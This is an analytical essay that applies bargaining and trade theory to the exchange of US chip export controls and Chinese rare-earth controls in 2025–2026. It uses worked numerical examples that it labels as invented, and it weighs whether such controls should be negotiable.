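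Suppose two identical countries each export one good to the other. At a price of *p* dollars, buyers in each country want 120 − *p* million units of the import, and foreign sellers supply *p* million. Without tariffs the price is \$60. A \$40 tariff raises the price buyers pay to \$80 and lowers the price sellers receive to \$40, so foreigners bear half of it. The table adds up the gains of each country's buyers, sellers and treasury. (These figures, like the others in the worked examples below, are invented.)

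| Tariffs | Country A's gain | Country B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$3.6 billion | \$3.6 billion |
| A charges \$40, B charges nothing | \$4.2 billion | \$2.6 billion |
| Both charge \$40 | \$3.2 billion | \$3.2 billion |
| Both charge \$20 | \$3.5 billion | \$3.5 billion |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does best by charging \$40 whatever the other does. If both halve their tariffs, each country's sellers receive \$50 a unit instead of \$40, but each country also pays \$50 for its imports, so the terms of trade do not change. Bagwell and Staiger call such cuts reciprocal, because each country's imports grow by as much as its exports. They show that both governments can gain from reciprocal cuts even if they want to protect certain industries for political reasons, provided that one country's tariffs hurt the other only through prices.

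Chip controls do not meet that condition. Washington cares less about the price China pays for an H100 than about what China can do with it. If Beijing lifts a restriction on rare earths in return for H100s, the effects on prices may cancel out, but China still has the chips. Concern about relative gains can also prevent a deal. In the table, moving from two \$40 tariffs to none brings each country \$400 million, but a government that counts every dollar its rival gains as a dollar lost sees no net gain.

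The tariff framework that the United States and China announced in September 2026 looks much like the textbook case. Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε καθεστώς χαμηλών δασμών ύψους 60 δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων* describes a "30 for 30" plan in which each country would let in \$30 billion of the other's goods at lower tariffs. The American list has 77 products, including electric shavers and child car seats, and the Chinese list has 1,619, including foie gras and camels. According to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026), the plan leaves out security-related sectors, and Washington refused to negotiate its chip controls at the summit.

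### A bargain over two controls

A deal on chips may still be possible after a refusal like that. John Nash's 1950 bargaining model shows when one exists. It starts from the threat point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Nash argued that reasonable negotiators will choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the threat point. If the sides can also pay each other, this deal splits the total gain equally.

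Suppose keeping a chip control is worth 10 to the United States, and lifting it is worth 6 to China. China has responded with a control on minerals. Keeping that control is worth 2 to China, and lifting it is worth 8 to the United States.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| US lifts the chip control | −10 | +6 |
| China lifts the counter-control | +8 | −2 |
| Both steps together | −2 | +4 |
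| Both steps, and China pays 3 | +1 | +1 |

A plain swap leaves the United States worse off, so a deal requires a side payment from China, such as farm purchases or lower tariffs. If China pays *T*, the product of the two countries' gains is (*T* − 2)(4 − *T*), which is largest when *T* is 3. If the chip control is worth 14 to the United States instead of 10, there is no deal, because the United States would need a payment of at least 6 and China would pay at most 4.

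In general, a deal is possible only if the two controls harm their targets more than they benefit the governments that impose them. Here the total harm is 6 + 8 = 14 and the total benefit is 10 + 2 = 12. The harm depends on how much the target wants the goods. Beijing has itself limited purchases of American chips, so lifting the chip control may be worth much less than 6 to Beijing. If it is worth only 3, the total harm falls to 11 and no deal is possible.

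The model also shows why a government might impose a control that it does not want to keep. Before China had a counter-control, the United States had no reason to lift its own control, since it would have lost 10 and China would have gained only 6. After China imposes a counter-control and makes the deal, it is 3 better off than at the start, and the United States is 7 worse off. Controls work best for this purpose when they harm the target a lot and matter little to the government imposing them. If each side adds a control that benefits itself by 1 and harms the other by 5, both gain 4 by dropping the new controls together, and neither has to pay the other.

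### Where the power to bargain comes from

Ernest Liu and David Yang's working paper "International Power" builds on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a country has power over a trading partner if stopping their trade would hurt the partner more. By that measure, a small trade can matter more than a large one, so a cost of 8 may be reasonable even for a trade in a few metals.

Suppose American factories buy \$100 million of Chinese magnets a year and would lose \$2 billion of output without them. If China stops selling, it loses at most \$100 million, so the difference in its favour is at least \$1.9 billion. Suppose China also buys \$10 billion of American soybeans a year. If it switched to Brazilian ones, it would pay 5 per cent more, an extra \$500 million, while American farmers would have to sell elsewhere for 10 per cent less and lose \$1 billion. The soybean trade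 is a hundred times as large, but the difference in China's favour is only \$500 million.

Trade can also affect how willing a government is to risk war. In *Trade in the shadow of war*, Thoenig (2024) combines a standard trade model with a model of diplomacy in which countries offer concessions to settle disputes. Talks sometimes fail because each side hides how much it would give up. The more a war would cost both sides, including in lost trade, the less likely they are to let it happen. He cites an estimate that the Second World War cost the countries fighting it an average of 6.6 per cent of their long-run GDP, plus another 2.5 per cent from lost trade.

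Thoenig finds that two countries that import a lot from each other are less likely to fight, while importing a lot from other countries tends to make war more likely, because a country that can buy elsewhere has less to lose. In his simulations the chance of war is usually tiny, but the concessions that prevent it can be large. A chip ban therefore affects the risk of war both by weakening the Chinese army and by removing some of the trade that China would lose by fighting. Once Washington has stopped those sales, it can no longer use the threat of stopping them to deter China.

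Olivier Kooi, an economist at the University of Chicago, turns this into advice on trade policy. In the model in *Power and Resilience* (Kooi 2024), two countries called Sovereign and Adversary divide a prize, and both lose if they fight over it. The country that would suffer less from a conflict can hold out for a larger share. Companies invest too little in preparing for conflict because the benefit is another security externality. Kooi recommends subsidies for this investment, not import barriers. When he simulates a war over Taiwan that stops only trade between Taiwan and the United States, extra American investment is most valuable in semiconductors.

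Sovereign can also make Adversary more vulnerable by keeping trade taxes low in peacetime and raising them in a conflict. Kooi gives the example of Russia selling cheap gas to Germany, so that Germans build factories that lose their value when the gas stops. This is a formal version of the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. But unlike gas, which is used up when burned, chips bought in peacetime still work after sales stop. Kooi also assumes that Sovereign can commit in advance to different taxes for peace and conflict.

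### Chips cannot be recalled

Governments usually cannot commit themselves to keeping a bargain, and no court can make them. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this is one reason countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Chips make the problem worse because a chip delivered today changes what each side can expect if the next round of talks fails.

Suppose the United States and China make the deal in the earlier table. After a year of deliveries, China has half of the computing power that the control would have denied it. Reimposing the control is now worth only 5 to the United States, and lifting it again is worth only 3 to China. China then brings back its counter-control.

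| | First bargain | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chip control to the US | 10 | 5 |
| Value to China of lifting it | 6 | 3 |
| US gain from dropping both controls | −2 | +3 |
| China's gain from dropping both controls | +4 | +1 |
| Payment that splits the gain equally | China pays 3 | US pays 1 |

China made concessions to get the first deal, and the United States has to make concessions to get the second. An American government that expects this will ask for more in the first deal, but most of what China can offer arrives over time. In September 2026, for example, China promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, but it could stop buying at any point.

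The problem affects Beijing too, because Americans can stockpile magnets and open new mines during a truce. If a year of truce also cut the cost of China's counter-control from 8 to 4, the second bargain would have no gain to share. China therefore has a reason to ration what it sells. American officials have repeatedly complained that magnets arrive too slowly, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). In May 2026, Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) put China's rare-earth exports at about half their pre-restriction level. Slow paperwork would produce the same figures, so they don't show that Beijing is rationing on purpose.

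The problem is smaller for chips because they age quickly, so a delivery of older models changes the threat point for only a few years. Case-by-case licences also let a government sell in instalments and stop if the other side stops doing its part. Rented computing power would be even better for bargaining, because the owner can switch it off in a day. Yet in November 2026 Washington tightened the limits on renting and kept those on sales fairly loose, so bargaining was evidently not its main concern that month.

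### The swaps of 2025

According to CSIS, the exchange of controls began with an escalation in 2025. China began requiring licences for seven rare earths in April, and exports slowed. In mid-May the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, and China stopped rare-earth exports to every country. Washington then restricted sales of chip design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. The ethane control was almost certainly imposed as a bargaining chip, because ethane has no clear military use.

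In June China agreed to issue rare-earth licences, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of the H20. According to CSIS, the United States also promised, at least implicitly, not to impose new controls on China.

It is less clear whether Washington really allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets. Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Greenbot, *U.S. clears Nvidia to resume AI chip shipments to China*). But he also told CNBC that the government had allowed the sales because the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest chip (Sims, *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*). Jensen Huang had also lobbied for the change. These explanations can all be true, because a control on an old chip is worth less to Washington and so takes a smaller concession, or less lobbying, to remove.

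The truce lasted about three months, until 29 September, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 October China answered with controls that looked much like American ones. A foreign company would need China's permission to export a product made outside China if Chinese rare-earth materials made up more than 0.1 per cent of it, or if its maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology (Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*).

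Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent. China suspended its October controls for a year and appeared to agree to buy soybeans again. It also paused the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States that it had imposed in December 2024 after an American chip rule. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) gives a separate end date for this pause, 27 November 2026.

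Both governments kept their older controls. China still required licences for the seven rare earths, and the American rules of 2022 and 2023 on AI chips stayed in force. Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* notes that the leaders left China's access to Nvidia chips unresolved. The two sides mostly traded controls that were a few weeks old and that they lost little by removing. The Nash example predicts this for controls that burden the country imposing them only slightly but do serious harm to the target. This does not prove that BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule as a bargaining chip. The agency had a sound reason for the rule, since a listed company can easily buy through a subsidiary, and it may have misjudged how strongly China would retaliate.

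### The H200 decision

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, less than six weeks after Busan. China made no public concession in return, so this was not an exchange like the one in June. Trump may have allowed the sales to preserve the truce. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) reports a fear in Washington that tougher chip limits could lead China to withhold rare earths. The government also had other reasons, including the dependence argument and the levy on each sale.

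If the United States offered the H200 as a concession, China was slow to accept it. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* reports, citing licensing data released by a House committee, that the US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Tech Times reported in mid-May that none of the ten approved buyers had received any H200s. Beijing did not want its companies to depend on these chips, so Washington could hardly expect much in return for allowing their sale.

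Trump hinted at a further concession in November 2026, when he told Fox News that the United States could allow sales of the Blackwell chip in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). As before, he was offering only chips that Washington would by then gain less from controlling.

### What happened when the suspensions ran out

The one-year truce agreed in Busan was due to end on 10 November 2026. According to Newsbeast, China proposed a much longer extension, but the United States opposed it. On 23 September Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension, to 10 January 2027. He said that China's record had not been perfect and that Washington wanted to see whether it improved (Yeni Şafak's *US and China extend bilateral trade truce through Jan. 10*). Short extensions are a sensible response to the commitment problem because neither side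 has to trust the other for long, but they leave companies unable to plan.

The governments kept to this timetable. On 9 November, the day before the Affiliates Rule would have returned, BIS extended the rule's suspension to 10 January. China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to the same date that day (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for its extension and did not consider the public's comments on the rule. The text of the rule has not changed, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) warns that it will take effect after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

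A week later BIS issued the remote-access rule. According to The Business Times, the truce rests on a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China allowed mineral exports. The new rule went against that bargain and could hurt China considerably. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

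| Date in November 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Extends suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Extends pause on October 2025 controls |
| 16 | Issues the remote-access rule | |
| 17 | | Threatens countermeasures if Washington persists |
| 19 | Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen | Official account of the meeting leaves out chips |
| 23 | Blacklists Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary | |
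| 24 | | Extends pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban |
| 25 | Announces plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China | |

The last Chinese step in the table matters most because Beijing chose not to add pressure. In 2025 it had answered the Affiliates Rule with sweeping controls within ten days. In 2026 its suspended ban on critical mineral exports would have returned on 28 November if it had done nothing, but eight days after the remote-access rule, it extended the suspension to 27 January. China still kept some pressure on. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who points out that ordinary licensing remains and that China still forbids sales to American military users.

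Beijing may have valued the tariff truce more than retaliation. It may also have been saving its retaliation for January, when all the suspensions end within about two weeks of each other. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February to obtain American licences, so the rule's full effect will come only after that. Either way, the episode is evidence that China's mineral controls do not stop Washington from tightening its chip rules. The controls probably made Washington more cautious for a year, since BIS did little that affected China between Busan and the spring of 2026, but they did not prevent the November rule.

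### Leaders who have to sell the deal at home

Robert Putnam's 1988 article "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" explains why leaders sometimes cannot keep such bargains. It describes negotiation as a game at two levels, in which leaders bargain with each other and each must also win approval at home from legislators, agencies or interest groups. Putnam called the set of deals that would win this approval a country's "win-set". An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

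In the Nash example, any payment from China between 2 and 4 leaves both sides better off, and the best deal under Nash's rule is 3. If Congress would block any deal that brought in less than 3.5, the best deal becomes 3.5, so the American negotiator gets more because Congress is harder to please. But if Congress insists on 5, there is no deal. Domestic opposition helps a negotiator only if its demands stay within what the other side would accept.

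Putnam also distinguished leaders who choose to break a deal from those who cannot get it approved at home, which he called involuntary defection. Beijing seems to have read the November rule as involuntary defection. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blamed domestic pressure and struggles between departments. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told NDTV in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that officials in Beijing saw divisions within the administration behind the latest curbs, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump. This would explain both Beijing's mild response and Trump's warm reception in Shenzhen, where Xi met him at the airport.

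The rule may also have been a bargaining tactic. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before he meets Chinese leaders. But he did not mention chips in his opening remarks to Xi, so if he wanted to trade this restriction, he did not do so in public.

The American win-set has probably shrunk since then. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an analyst quoted by CNA thinks this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promises. Farm trade is easier for both governments, and Congress has little reason to oppose soybean sales, which may be why Trump's opening remarks dwelt on farm trade.

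### Should chip controls be negotiable?

Kate Koren and three colleagues at CSIS argue that export controls should not be used as bargaining chips. Their main argument is that if a government gives up a control in exchange for farm purchases, others will doubt that the control was ever about security. They also maintain that the United States never bargained with export controls before this period, and changed them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. This historical claim is too strong, though their main argument does not depend on it. Washington backed more exceptions to its allies' control lists during the détente of the 1970s, and in 2018 Trump brought the penalty on the Chinese company ZTE into his trade talks.

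Suppose an ally thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington imposed a control for security reasons and a 20 per cent chance that it wanted leverage. Suppose also that a government that cares about security would trade the control away one time in five, and one that wants leverage would do so four times in five. If Washington trades it, the ally should cut its estimate of a security motive from 80 to 50 per cent. A second trade would cut it to 20 per cent. If Washington instead refuses the second trade, the estimate returns to 80 per cent, so the American refusal to discuss chips in September 2026 may have restored some of the credibility lost over the H20.

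Allies also lose directly. If Washington persuades the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar restrictions and then lifts its own, Dutch and Japanese companies have given up sales for nothing. A truce between Washington and Beijing does not protect allies from Chinese retaliation either. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan. CSIS reports that in the first two months, shipments of the controlled products fell by 43 per cent and shipments of rare earths by 78 per cent. Chatham House says that countries aligned with the United States now have reason to spread their AI infrastructure among several partners instead of relying on a system that Washington controls.

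When Washington bargains over export controls, China can conclude that retaliation works and that American supplies are unreliable even when sales are allowed. Joe Mazur, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, saw the Busan truce as vindicating a strategy of never striking first but always striking back. After the H20 reversal, the head of a Chinese electronics website told AFP that Chinese companies were sticking with domestic chips because nobody could tell how long the opening would last (CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light to sell China*). When Washington cut off chip design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese software companies and continued to do so after sales resumed. A control imposed purely for leverage can therefore drive customers away from the seller long after the bargain is over.

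The case for negotiating begins with the harm that China's own export controls do to American security. If a shortage of magnets would weaken the American military more than a batch of H20s would strengthen the Chinese one, then trading H20s for magnets is justified on security grounds, and refusing on principle would be a mistake. Rivals have bargained over security before, as when Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. But those treaties capped weapons on both sides, whereas lifting a chip control increases the rival's capabilities.

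Another argument for flexibility draws on Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining and war Kooi builds on. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if the target believes it will be spared when it complies. If China expects Washington to keep the chip controls whatever China does, the controls give it no reason to change its behaviour. This matters for controls that aim to influence Beijing, such as a listing that punishes a company for selling to Iran, but much less for the main chip thresholds, which are meant to deny China computing power however it behaves.

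The Nash example suggests a rule that falls between the two positions. A government can safely trade away controls that are worth little to it and can be reimposed later with nearly the same effect. The Affiliates Rule fits this description fairly well, because BIS could bring it back in January and only the purchases subsidiaries made in the meantime would escape it. Controls on the H20 fit less well, because delivered chips stay in China, although each one is weak. Controls on a current top chip such as Blackwell meet neither condition.

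CSIS proposes that the two governments negotiate over procedures instead, including standards for adding goods and companies to the lists, ways of checking end users, and limits on how far each country's rules reach abroad. Neither side would have to give up a control it values, so a deal might be possible even if the chip controls are worth 14 to Washington. Both governments would still have to keep their word about rules that either can rewrite within days.
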